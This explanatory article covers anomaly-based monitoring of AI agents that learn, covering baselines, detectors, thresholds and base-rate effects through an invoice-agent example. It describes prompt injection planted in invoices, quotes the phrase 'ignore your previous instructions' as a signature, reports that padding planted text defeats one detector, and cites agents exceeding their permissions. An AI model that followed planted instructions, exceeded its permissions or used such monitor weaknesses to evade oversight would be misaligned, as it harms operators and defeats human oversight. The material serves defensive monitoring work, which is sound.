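# The normal baseline when monitoring AI agents that learn

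## How monitoring for unusual behaviour works

In anomaly-based monitoring, a computer security method, software compares what a system is doing with a model of what it normally does, which security teams call a baseline. The software alerts a person when the two differ by too much. Banks use the same idea to detect the use of stolen cards, and companies have long used it to detect the use of stolen passwords.

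Companies now monitor AI agents for unusual behaviour too, but an agent that learns from its work should behave differently in June than it did in January. If the monitor flags every change, the security team will get too many false alarms. It can't simply allow every change either, because some will be harmful.

### Agents, tools and traces

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and chooses many of those steps itself. A language model alone only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, programs it can call to search a database, send an email or make a payment.

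Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that they write during one task and consult in later ones. Memory matters for monitoring because it can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the underlying model. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) looks for this effect in the values an agent passes to its tools. The procedure records each value across five baseline runs, then marks which values changed in the biased runs, with particular attention to those that matter for security.

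Suppose a company runs 20 copies of an agent that handles invoices from suppliers. Together the copies complete 200,000 sessions a month, where a session is one run of the agent on one task, from request to finish. Two of those sessions, or one in 100,000, are harmful, such as when the agent pays a fraudster or sends one supplier's prices to another. Each copy would have a harmful session about once every ten months. The agents keep notes on suppliers, such as that a certain firm always bills freight separately, and the company occasionally gives them a new tool.

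In an ordinary session, an invoice arrives by email. The agent calls a tool that extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. It looks the supplier up in the company's database, reads its own notes, checks the amount against the purchase order and schedules the payment. The trace is a record of the session's tool calls, their arguments (the values the agent passed, such as the amount), their results and their order.

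A monitor can miss a great deal if the trace leaves out the arguments or results of tool calls. Without the arguments, a payment of $400 looks the same as one of $400,000. An attack can also arrive in a result, for example when someone writes instructions into an invoice, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the company. In one set-up in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), the monitor received the name and arguments of each tool call but not the result, so the planted text never reached it.

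Some companies cannot even tell which agent left a given trace. One software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). A security team may see the network traffic from such a burst and still struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job.

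### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Agent monitoring takes most of its ideas from intrusion detection, a field decades older than language models. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. An incident is a violation of security policies or standard practices, or an imminent threat of one.

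The definition is broader than the word "intrusion" suggests. The bulletin's list of causes includes authorised users who misuse their privileges, and people who type the wrong address and try to connect to a system they have no permission to use. An agent could do either without an attacker's involvement. The full guide behind the bulletin, NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), has no finished revision, as NIST released a draft in 2012 but later retired the draft.

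Signature detection, one of two classic ways to look for incidents, uses software that stores a pattern for each known attack and raises an alarm when something matches. For the invoice agents, one signature might be the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" in the text of an invoice, and another might be an account number used in earlier frauds. These alarms are easy to act on because each one identifies the pattern that triggered it. But anything missing from the list passes as normal, including attacks that nobody has catalogued yet.

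Anomaly detection starts from a description of normal behaviour and treats everything else as suspect. It may therefore catch a new attack, but it also flags new behaviour that is harmless, which is a large part of what a learning agent is meant to do.

The anomaly approach goes back to "An Intrusion-Detection Model", a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Denning reasoned that anyone exploiting a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in its audit records (the logs of who did what) should reveal the attack. The model keeps a historical profile for each user, compares each new audit record with the right profile, reports anomalies, and updates the profile when necessary. It does not depend on a particular type of computer, weakness or intrusion, which helps to explain why it is so easy to apply to AI agents.

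Denning's model is relevant to agents that learn because it included an update step from the start, so the field has always assumed that normal behaviour changes. The model also assumes that attackers behave unusually. That assumption fails whenever harmful behaviour looks ordinary, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary work will look unusual.

Detectors built for agents draw on both traditions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes several. TraceAegis, which is close to Denning's approach, builds a graph from each trace and checks new traces against templates it has learned. It scores above 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. But it needs labelled templates for each scenario, so an invoice agent that gained a new tool would presumably need new templates.

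Another system used 35,000 synthetic traces and learned from labelled examples of attacks, so it is closer to signature detection. It raised a false alarm on 66.7% of harmless data, so learning from known attacks does not always prevent false alarms.

### From record to alarm

An anomaly monitor records behaviour, compares it with the baseline, scores it and raises an alarm. A person then reviews the alarm, somebody updates the baseline, and the loop repeats. One session of the invoice agent shows the whole loop.

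The monitor first records the trace, and the software then converts it into a form that can be compared. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on analysing computer logs with language models, finds that researchers commonly cut the logs into sessions or time windows, encode each sequence as a template, a set of numbers or raw text, and then compute an anomaly score or label. Real monitors can use many features of a trace at once, but to keep the arithmetic short, the monitor in this example uses only the number of tool calls.

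Say that the baseline sessions average 6 tool calls, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.5. Today one of the agents processes an invoice with 12 calls. The deviation score, a number for how far the session lies from the baseline, is then:

(12 − 6) / 1.5 = 4

The company has set the monitor to raise an alarm for any score above a threshold of 3, so the session triggers one. A lower threshold would catch more harmful sessions but also interrupt more harmless ones. The right threshold depends heavily on how rare harmful sessions are.

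A person then reviews the trace to work out what happened. Anomalies in logs typically point to faults, misconfigurations or drops in performance, according to *LLM4Log*, so the reviewer is unlikely to find an attacker. Investigating unusual activity can take hours, as Pogorelec notes, and the payment may have gone out by then, because this kind of detection works on events that have already happened. A company can reduce that risk by holding flagged payments until someone has reviewed them. In NIST's terms, this turns a detection system into a prevention system, because it also tries to stop the incident.

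In this case the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Last week the company gave the agents a tool for checking tax codes, and the agent now calls it once for every line of an invoice. Sessions with 12 calls will be common, and an alarm on each would be useless, so the security team updates the baseline.

Updating the baseline can let harmful sessions through. Suppose that after a month half the sessions still average 6 calls and half average 12, each group with the same spread as before. If the team recomputes the baseline from that month, the average rises to 9 and the standard deviation to about 3.4. A 12-call session now scores 0.9 and correctly raises no alarm. But the old baseline raised an alarm at 11 or more calls, and the new one does so only at 20 or more. A harmful session with 15 calls, which the monitor would have caught in January, now goes through. Recomputing the baseline after the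 agent gained a useful tool made the range of normal behaviour much wider, without any attack on the baseline or error in the calculation.

### Three meanings of "normal"

Calling an agent's action "normal" can mean at least three things. The action is usual if it is frequent in the record, authorised if the operator (the company running the agent) permits it, and safe if its effects are harmless. A baseline built from past traces measures only how usual an action is. People often take this as evidence that the action is also authorised and safe, and much of the time they are right, because most of what a working agent does is both permitted and harmless.

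The invoice agents can easily do something that is both usual and unsafe. For example, a fraudster posing as a supplier emails to say that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the account number and pays the next invoice into the fraudster's account. With enough suppliers, real requests like this arrive every week, so the baseline contains plenty of similar sessions and the deviation score is low.

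Attackers have good reason to copy normal behaviour, such as the routine of a real supplier, because a baseline accepts it. Abnormal AI (2026), a security company, analysed nearly 800,000 email attacks on more than 4,600 organisations in the second half of 2025. It found that 61% of business email compromise, a type of fraud in which criminals pose as a trusted business contact, was related to vendors, and that attackers increasingly mimicked everyday workflows. The company sells protection against such attacks, so the exact share deserves some caution.

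An authorised action can still be unusual. In a yearly audit, for example, the auditors ask for every invoice from one supplier over seven years, and the agent opens several thousand archived files in a single session, which it does at no other time. The session is approved and harmless, but it may well get the highest deviation score of the year. Human users cause the same problem. In the survey behind Pogorelec's article, a healthcare security leader described authorised users who might sign in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A system that treats a long absence as suspicious will flag these users even though they are doing their jobs normally.

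Unauthorised behaviour can also be frequent. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey that the agent-security vendor Zenity commissioned, 53% of organisations reported agents exceeding their intended permissions. If an agent does this repeatedly during the weeks when a company collects baseline data, the baseline will include the violations, and later ones will look ordinary.

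Whether an action is authorised does not determine whether it is safe either. The invoice agent was authorised to update an account number, and the company still lost the money. Conversely, the attempt in NIST's example of the mistyped address is unauthorised but may do no damage.

A reviewer usually needs information from outside the baseline. An agent often acts for someone else, and it may open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. Pogorelec writes that to judge such an action, a security team may need to know what the person asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fit the assignment. The team can't learn these things from how often the action happened in the past.

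### Security teams and agent baselines in 2026

In a survey that Abnormal AI published on 5 November 2026, 46% of security professionals said they were unable to establish safe baselines for the activity of AI agents, according to *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026). Pogorelec, writing about the same survey, refers to baselines for "normal" behaviour rather than "safe" ones. These are different requirements, since a team could establish what behaviour is normal for an agent without establishing that it is safe.

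The answers were also oddly split. About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing and maintaining such baselines, which leaves few in the middle. Some companies may be far ahead of others. Respondents may also have defined "baseline" differently. A team that logs its agents' tool calls and charts the averages might call that a baseline, while a stricter team would not.

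About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, the accounts that software uses to access systems, than from people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins, and only about half kept them for AI agents. This mismatch may arise partly because non-human identities include service accounts that do routine tasks such as scheduled backups. A backup that starts at the same hour every night has a very narrow baseline, and almost any departure from it is worth checking. Unusual behaviour is much harder to detect in an agent that chooses its own steps, and confidence about monitoring service accounts may not extend to such agents.

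Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells behavioural monitoring. About a month before the survey came out, it added a product called AI Agent Security, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*. A finding that nearly half of security professionals cannot do what the product is for helps advertise that product. The respondents were also rating their own organisations, not testing whether a baseline catches anything. The 46% is fair evidence that many teams are unsure of themselves, but much weaker evidence of how many baselines would fail in practice.

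Despite these doubts, 43% of the survey's respondents expected AI agents to get the most new spending on behavioural monitoring over the next two years. API integrations, the links through which applications exchange data, came second with less than a third of that share.

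## What a monitor records and how it builds a baseline

A monitor can measure many things in a trace, including the number of tool calls, their order, which tools the agent used, what arguments it passed, where it sent data and the meaning of the text. The choice of what to measure determines which harmful sessions the monitor can catch and which harmless changes in the agent will set it off.

A monitor builds its baseline from a stream of events. The platform in *BekchiAI* (2026), for example, receives an event whenever a session starts, a policy blocks the agent, or the agent calls its language model, calls a tool or opens a web address. A tool event includes the tool's name, the arguments and whether the call succeeded. A model event includes how long the call took and the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

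The monitor builds a baseline by summarising events over some period. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting each agent's metrics for two to four weeks. In two weeks each invoice agent completes about 5,000 sessions, plenty to work out how many tool calls are usual. But those weeks probably won't include the yearly audit, so the audit will look abnormal however many ordinary sessions the baseline contains.

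### Counts, rates and the mix of tools

Counts and rates, such as calls per session, payments per hour and tokens per task, are the easiest features to collect. AWS also recommends tracking how often an agent hands a case to a person. The monitor usually scores a value by how many standard deviations it is from the average, as with the 12-call invoice.

A count catches large changes in activity, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop or copying the whole supplier database. It misses a single payment to a fraudster, which raises the day's payments by only one. Harmless changes in workload, such as the month-end rush or a supplier starting to send longer invoices, easily shift the count.

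A monitor can also look at several counts together. One detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes each hour of activity by several measures, including the number of actions, refusals, destinations and bytes, and the share of activity outside working hours. It then applies an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that gives a high score to any point it can separate from the rest with a few random cuts. An hour can therefore get a high score for an odd combination of numbers, even if each number is ordinary on its own.

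The mix of tools is the share of calls that goes to each tool. Monitoring it would catch an invoice agent that suddenly began exporting files, but the mix also changes when the company itself gives the agent a new tool. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* measures this effect on synthetic traces by hiding the names of tools that the detectors had learned. One detector used counts of calls to each tool along with general features such as session length. Its rate of alarms on harmless sessions rose from 19.2% with no names hidden to 65.7% with all of them hidden. For a neural network that read the tools in order, the rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A third detector did not use tool names, so its rate stayed at 28.4%.

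The neural network was the best of the three when the tools were familiar and the worst when they were all new. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training prevented much of this decline. The network's false alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, although the network still became worse at telling attacks from harmless sessions.

The general features, which ignore tool names, depended heavily on the length of the tools' results, and an attacker who plants text in a result can lengthen it. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted text cut the share of attacks that the first detector caught from 77.1% to 3.3%. The researchers did not check whether the longer texts would still hijack an agent.

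### Arguments and destinations

In the bank-change fraud, the agent calls its usual tools in the usual order and the usual number of times. Only the account number is different, so the monitor has to read the arguments of each tool call.

A simple method is to check for novelty. A detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* flags any pairing of an entity and an attribute that did not occur while it was learning, such as a service sending data to a new destination. With the invoice agents, it would flag the first payment to the fraudster's account, but also the first payment to every new supplier and the first payment after any real supplier changes banks.

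Another method compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* compares a detector that read embeddings of the tool calls' arguments and results with one that read only tool names, the length of results and a numerical code for the arguments. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session, where 0.5 is guesswork. Reading the content raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.917. Most attacks in the data changed the values passing through the tools rather than the choice of tools, so the detector without the content had little evidence of them. A company that cannot let its monitor read invoices, perhaps for privacy reasons, may have to accept the weaker detector.

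Even the better detector caught only 36.8% of attacks that changed just an argument, compared with 86.9% of those that changed both arguments and results. The first figure comes from 57 attacks and a single training run, but a plausible explanation is that replacing one file path or identifier with another hardly changes the embedding. The same is probably true of account numbers, so checking whether the agent has paid an account before should work better than measuring similarity.

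### The order of calls

Baselines built on the order of events go back to work on the Unix operating system in the 1990s. A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or send data. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by which system calls tend to occur close together. In early experiments, this definition stayed stable while standard programs ran normally, and it detected several common intrusions involving the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr.

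The same idea works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose an ordinary invoice session makes five calls: extract the details, look up the supplier, read the notes, check the purchase order, and pay. The baseline stores every sequence of three consecutive calls, and the deviation score is the share of three-call sequences in a new session that are not in the baseline.

Now the agent skips the purchase order and pays straight after reading its notes. The session has two runs of three calls. The baseline contains "extract, look up, read" but not "look up, read, pay", so the score is 1/2. In another session, the agent does everything properly and also calls the new tax-code tool once before paying. Two of that session's four runs are new, so its score is also 1/2. A sequence baseline detects skipped and reordered steps, but here the score doesn't show whether a check was skipped or added.

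Agents are harder to describe this way than Unix programs. A mail program's code stays the same until someone installs a new version, while an agent may read its notes before looking up the supplier one day and afterward the next. Both orders are fine, so the baseline needs examples of both.

*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) reports collecting normal behaviour in two ways, by running each program in as many normal ways as possible and by tracing it in real use. The invoice company has the same choice. It can write test invoices to cover rare cases, but its staff won't think of everything suppliers send. Live traces are more realistic, but some may already include harmful behaviour.

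A monitor can also compare a session with the agent's plan instead of its past behavior. *BekchiAI* describes a check that compares the tools an agent planned to use with the tools it then called. An invoice agent that has learned to use the tax-code tool will presumably include it in the plan, so the change raises no alarm. But the agent supplies the plan, so if it reads a planted instruction before planning, the plan may include the harmful call too.

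### The meaning of the text

A monitor can apply embeddings to everything in a session, including emails and the agent's notes. It could then catch an email that gives one supplier another's prices, even if the agent emails suppliers all day with the same tool. It could also react to a new invoice template, a supplier who writes in Portuguese, or a new language model that phrases the agent's emails differently.

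How the monitor combines the steps also affects what it can detect. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first tried averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and looking for outliers with standard methods. None scored above 0.69 on F1, because one bad step barely changes the average when the other steps are good.

### The AEBA draft

There is no agreed standard for what an agent's baseline should contain. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, posted it in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF listed it as an individual draft and had not assigned it to a publication stream. Sharif posted a second version on 26 August 2026, which keeps the same baseline fields and score and expires on 27 February 2027.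 AEBA is still one author's proposal, and Sharif reports no tests of how well it detects anything.

The minimal baseline has seven fields. The last column gives a harmless change at the invoice company that could move each one.

| Field | What it holds | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Events per minute: average, standard deviation, median, 95th and 99th percentiles | Month-end rush |
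| Category mix | Share of events of each kind, such as tool use, payment or delegation | An extra check before each payment |
| Tool diversity | Number of different tools used per unit of time | A new tool |
| Cost per task | Tokens or computing cost | A cheaper language model |
| Payment recipient concentration | How far payments go to a few recipients | Two suppliers merge |
| Peer-group membership | The group of similar agents it belongs to | A new role |
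| Operational schedule, where relevant | Activity by hour and weekday | An office opens in another time zone |

The draft suggests measuring the concentration of payments with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. The index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if an agent divides its payments equally among ten accounts, and 1 if it sends everything to one account. It would rise if a hijacked agent began sending most of its money to one account. But if a fraudster's account replaces one of the ten and receives the same tenth of the payments, the index stays at 0.1, so this field would not reveal the bank-change fraud.

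None of the fields describes the order of calls or the meaning of text. The draft handles sequences with separate rules for known malicious patterns, which is signature detection. Implementers can add their own fields. They must compute the baseline over both a short and a long time window, and sign a record of each change to the agent's software.

Every event gets a deviation score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the behaviour is identical to the baseline and 1 means the largest deviation seen while the baseline was forming. The score combines the event rate, the category mix, how likely the choice of tool was, and agreement with the peer group. Implementers choose the weights but must disclose them to whoever receives the alerts.

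The weights can change the score a lot. Suppose the agent calls a very unlikely tool, so the tool component is 1 and the other three are 0. If the score is a weighted average, a monitor with equal weights gives the event 0.25, while one that puts 70% of the weight on tool choice gives it 0.7. Both monitors follow the draft, so an AEBA score is hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

Sharif illustrates the method with an imagined attack on a shopping agent. The agent normally makes 95% of its payments through one payment service, in amounts around $40, and produces eight events a minute. A planted instruction makes it repeatedly send $5,000 to a new recipient through another service, at 30 events a minute. Almost any monitor would notice that. A single $40 payment to the same recipient through the usual service would be much harder to spot, because the new recipient would be the only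 clue.

### Three detectors and the agents they were tested on

Research detectors use more of the trace than AEBA's minimal baseline covers, and several have impressive scores. How well those scores apply to an agent that learns depends largely on whether the tested agent changed after the detector had learned what was normal.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only tool-call traces, which a company can collect without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It sorts tools into levels according to the order in which normal traces use them, and allows tools on the same level to be used in any order. It then splits each trace into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to the orthopaedics department. It flags a new trace that contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks one of these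 conditions.

The researchers built two agents for the test, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests, and produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half the abnormal traces followed an unfamiliar path, and the rest followed a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis scored an F1 of 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent, so the earlier figure of above 0.94 holds only for the hospital agent. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the scores fell to 0.814 and 0.739.

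In a further test at a technology company, TraceAegis found 132 of 140 anomalies planted in the path of an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. This figure does not measure false alarms.

None of these agents learned anything during the tests, and all of them followed largely fixed workflows. The scores show that TraceAegis can recognise departures from a stable routine. Under its rules, every session that used a new tool would raise an alarm until someone rebuilt the baseline. New traces can add to the accepted relations between tools but never remove any, so if the invoice agents permanently stopped using a risky procedure, the baseline would still accept it.

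In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes more than attacks. They started from correct traces in five fields, including mathematics, web browsing and the control of simulated robots. They damaged one step in each, for instance by inserting a wrong tool call or a pointless loop, and had a language model continue from there. This gave them about 63,000 traces, half correct and half damaged, with the location of each error known. They then trained a small language model to judge a trace and identify the first bad step.

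On unseen traces from the same tasks, TrajAD reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the normal and abnormal classes) of 81.81%. It identified the exact step and gave a recognisable description of the error in 53.75% of cases, while untrained models did so in less than 10%. A version trained without any robot-control traces scored 83.09% when tested only on those traces. This was almost as high as the 83.84% of a version trained with them, but it was clearly worse at locating the error.

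That result is encouraging for monitoring agents whose work changes, because TrajAD learns what correct work looks like in general and keeps no history of a particular agent. But the test replaced one kind of work with another, and no agent in it changed through experience. TrajAD also treats unnecessary steps as anomalies, so it might flag an invoice agent that had learned to check tax codes, since the payment would have gone through without the check.

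Advani built Trajectory Guard for speed. One part of its neural network learns whether a trace suits the task, and another learns to reconstruct the sequence of steps and does so poorly when the sequence is unusual. Advani trained it on 5,752 good traces from two public datasets. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three bad steps into other good traces from the same datasets. The F1 score was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. Scoring a trace took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 557 to 735 milliseconds for the language models that Advani used as judges through online services.

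The good traces in the test came from the same sources as those in training, so these F1 scores also measure performance on unchanged behaviour. Advani tried the detector on traces from other agents, and it caught 86% of the anomalies in one collection and 92% in another. Neither collection included normal traces, so a detector that flagged every trace would have caught 100%. The detector also did worse on long traces, with an F1 of 0.96 for those of two to five steps and 0.87 for those of 11 or more. It may therefore work less well on the invoice agents, whose sessions got longer with the tax-code tool.

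Other evaluations have similar gaps. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits eleven, and none followed one agent from before it learned something to afterwards. Eight tested some kind of change, such as new tasks or new types of anomaly. The closest to an agent gaining a tool was a test of a detector called Praetor, in which researchers replaced 20% of the tools, but only in harmless sessions.

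### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Commercial products monitor agents that change. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes one with three layers. The first uses fast statistical and machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions. The second analyzes those sessions more slowly and explains the result in ordinary language. The third examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

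The service needs the text of prompts and responses so that it can consider meaning as well as counts. It analyzes logs in the background, so it does not slow the agent. Customers must request access, and the service covers only agents built with Google's development kit and hosted on its platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, it runs alongside a separate product, closer to signature detection, that looks for malicious activity such as connections to known bad addresses.

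The first layer matters most for the baseline, because the deeper analysis examines the sessions it flags. If the fast models classify the bank-change fraud as ordinary, it may never reach the slower analysis. The later layers seem to depend less on history. Google Cloud says the service detects agents that abandon their declared role or depart from their instructions, and both depend on what the operator authorised.

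Google Cloud's overview does not explain how the fast models decide what is usual. It gives no learning period or update schedule, and it does not specify whether each agent has its own baseline or shares one with others. A company that gave its agents a tax-code tool could not tell from it whether the extra calls would look unusual for a day, a month or indefinitely. AWS, by contrast, tells customers to build a baseline for each agent and update it regularly.

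## Alarm thresholds when harmful behaviour is rare

When harmful sessions are rare, almost all of a monitor's alarms can be false, even if it catches almost every harmful session and flags very few harmless ones. The invoice company has 99,999 harmless sessions for each harmful one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless sessions produces more false alarms than true ones.

### Calculating precision

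Precision is the share of alarms that point to a harmful session. To calculate it, let H mean that a session is harmful and A that it raises an alarm. The calculation needs these probabilities:

- P(H), the base rate, is the share of all sessions that are harmful.
- P(A | H), the detection rate, is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alarm. The vertical bar means "given".
- P(A | not H), the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm.

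Sessions that are harmful and raise an alarm make up a share P(H) × P(A | H) of the total. Sessions that are harmless and raise one anyway make up P(not H) × P(A | not H), where P(not H) is 1 − P(H). Precision, or P(H | A), is the first share divided by the sum of the two. This is Bayes' rule:

P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) / [P(H) × P(A | H) + P(not H) × P(A | not H)]

Suppose the invoice company's monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The two harmful sessions a month produce 1.98 alarms on average, and the 199,998 harmless ones produce about 200. Precision is 1.98 / 201.98, or about 1%, so a reviewer has to check about 100 alarms to find one harmful session.

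| False-positive rate | False alarms a month | True alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 2% | 4,000 | 1.98 | 0.05% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 2 | 1.98 | 50% |

The middle row shows what could happen if the agents learned new ways of working and their harmless sessions began to look odd more often. Only one alarm in about 2,000 would then be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

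A better detection rate hardly helps. Catching every harmful session, instead of 99% of them, would raise precision from 0.98% to 0.99%.

### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this calculation to computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

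Axelsson then imagined a small Unix network with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be real.

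If each group of 10 records counts as one event, the network has 100,000 events a day, and that rate means one false alarm a day. If the target were 100 false alarms a day across the whole network, at most two of the 102 alarms would be real, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false, but suspected that even this was optimistic. Research on operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would have lost faith in a device whose alarms were false that often. Axelsson knew of no similar experiments in intrusion detection.

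Few detectors of the time met the requirement. The two anomaly detectors in one study had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A detector that learned patterns in Unix system calls came close, but the researchers measured its false alarms on held-out data from the same normal dataset they used for training.

Axelsson also discussed an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detectors were much worse at catching unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones but didn't raise more false alarms. Axelsson suspected that the evaluators had changed the attacks between training and testing but kept the ordinary traffic the same. If so, the test couldn't show how the detectors would react to new but harmless behaviour, which is what a learning agent produces.

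### The cost of a stricter threshold

The company could raise the threshold. In the earlier example, sessions averaged 6 tool calls with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the monitor raised an alarm for any score above 3. If the number of calls follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 0.135% of harmless sessions score above 3, or 270 false alarms a month. To reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000, the company would need a threshold of about 4.26. The monitor would then raise an alarm at 13 calls instead of 11.

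If harmful sessions average 12 calls, with the same spread, the old threshold catches about 84% of them and the new one about 40%. The new threshold raises precision from 0.6% to 28% but misses more than half of the harmful sessions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed session does compared with the work of reviewing a few hundred alarms.

The bell curve is least reliable at the extremes, where the threshold lies, because real workloads usually include more very long sessions than it predicts. The company would do better to set the threshold from a count of real sessions, but rare errors take a long time to count. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without a single alarm. The agents would take six weeks to run that many, and if they learn something in the fourth week,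 the result will partly describe how they behaved before they learned it.

Research tests are much smaller. The test of TraceAegis used 1,300 normal traces for each agent. Even zero false alarms would only have shown that the false alarm rate was probably below 0.23%, which could still mean up to 460 false alarms a month at the invoice company.

### Why test scores look better

Harmful examples are far more common in most tests than in real work, which makes precision look better than it will be in use. The invoice company's monitor, which has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would score an F1 of 0.99 on a test with 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. With the same error rates, it would score about 0.02 on the company's real sessions, because a much smaller share of them are harmful.

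*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector that had this problem. Attackers often misuse programs that come with Windows, so antivirus software finds no malicious file to flag. Stamp trained models to recognise this misuse from the text of commands. Average precision in testing was 0.998. In a further trial, the detector caught all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from its training data, while Windows Defender caught 8.

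Stamp then ran the detector on a live stream of commands from many computers and got far more false positives than expected. Stamp attributed this to the base rate and advised against sending such a detector's alerts to analysts without at least some filtering. The detector had learned from labelled attacks, so the problem isn't limited to anomaly detection.

Some published figures are also hard to compare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found several conflicting definitions of "false alarm rate". Some researchers divide false alarms by all harmless events, which gives 0.1% for the invoice company's monitor. Others divide them by all alarms, which gives 99%, and others use the term for the share of attacks that the detector missed, which is 1%. Erbacher also objects to accuracy as a measure, meaning the share of events that a detector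 classifies correctly. At the invoice company, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

Erbacher concluded that in nearly twenty years false-positive rates had fallen at most tenfold, while the volume of data had grown by much more. He applied a rate of 0.37%, close to the best in published research, to a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day. At that rate, a detector that classifies each packet (a small unit of network data) separately would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can review about 12 alarms an hour, so the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift.

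That is an extreme case, and Erbacher accepts that monitoring larger units causes less trouble. At the same 0.37% rate, the invoice company's sessions would produce 740 false alarms a month, which would take about 62 hours to review. Some detectors for agents do worse. The neural network with a 4.5% false alarm rate on familiar tools would raise 9,000 a month.

### Anomalies and attacks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a different objection to anomaly detection. A detector finds activity that differs from its training data, but network operators want to find attacks. Sommer and Paxson called this mismatch a semantic gap. Even a perfect model of normal behaviour would not close it, because harmless activity can also be unusual.

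For example, the monitor correctly flagged the invoice session with 12 tool calls as unusual, so the calculation had no mistake to fix. The alarm counts as false only because the reviewer was looking for harm. A more precise baseline might even raise more alarms of this kind, because it would detect smaller changes in how the agents work.

Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them, and that errors have more serious consequences in security than in many other uses. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. They advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to work out why a detector succeeds or fails.

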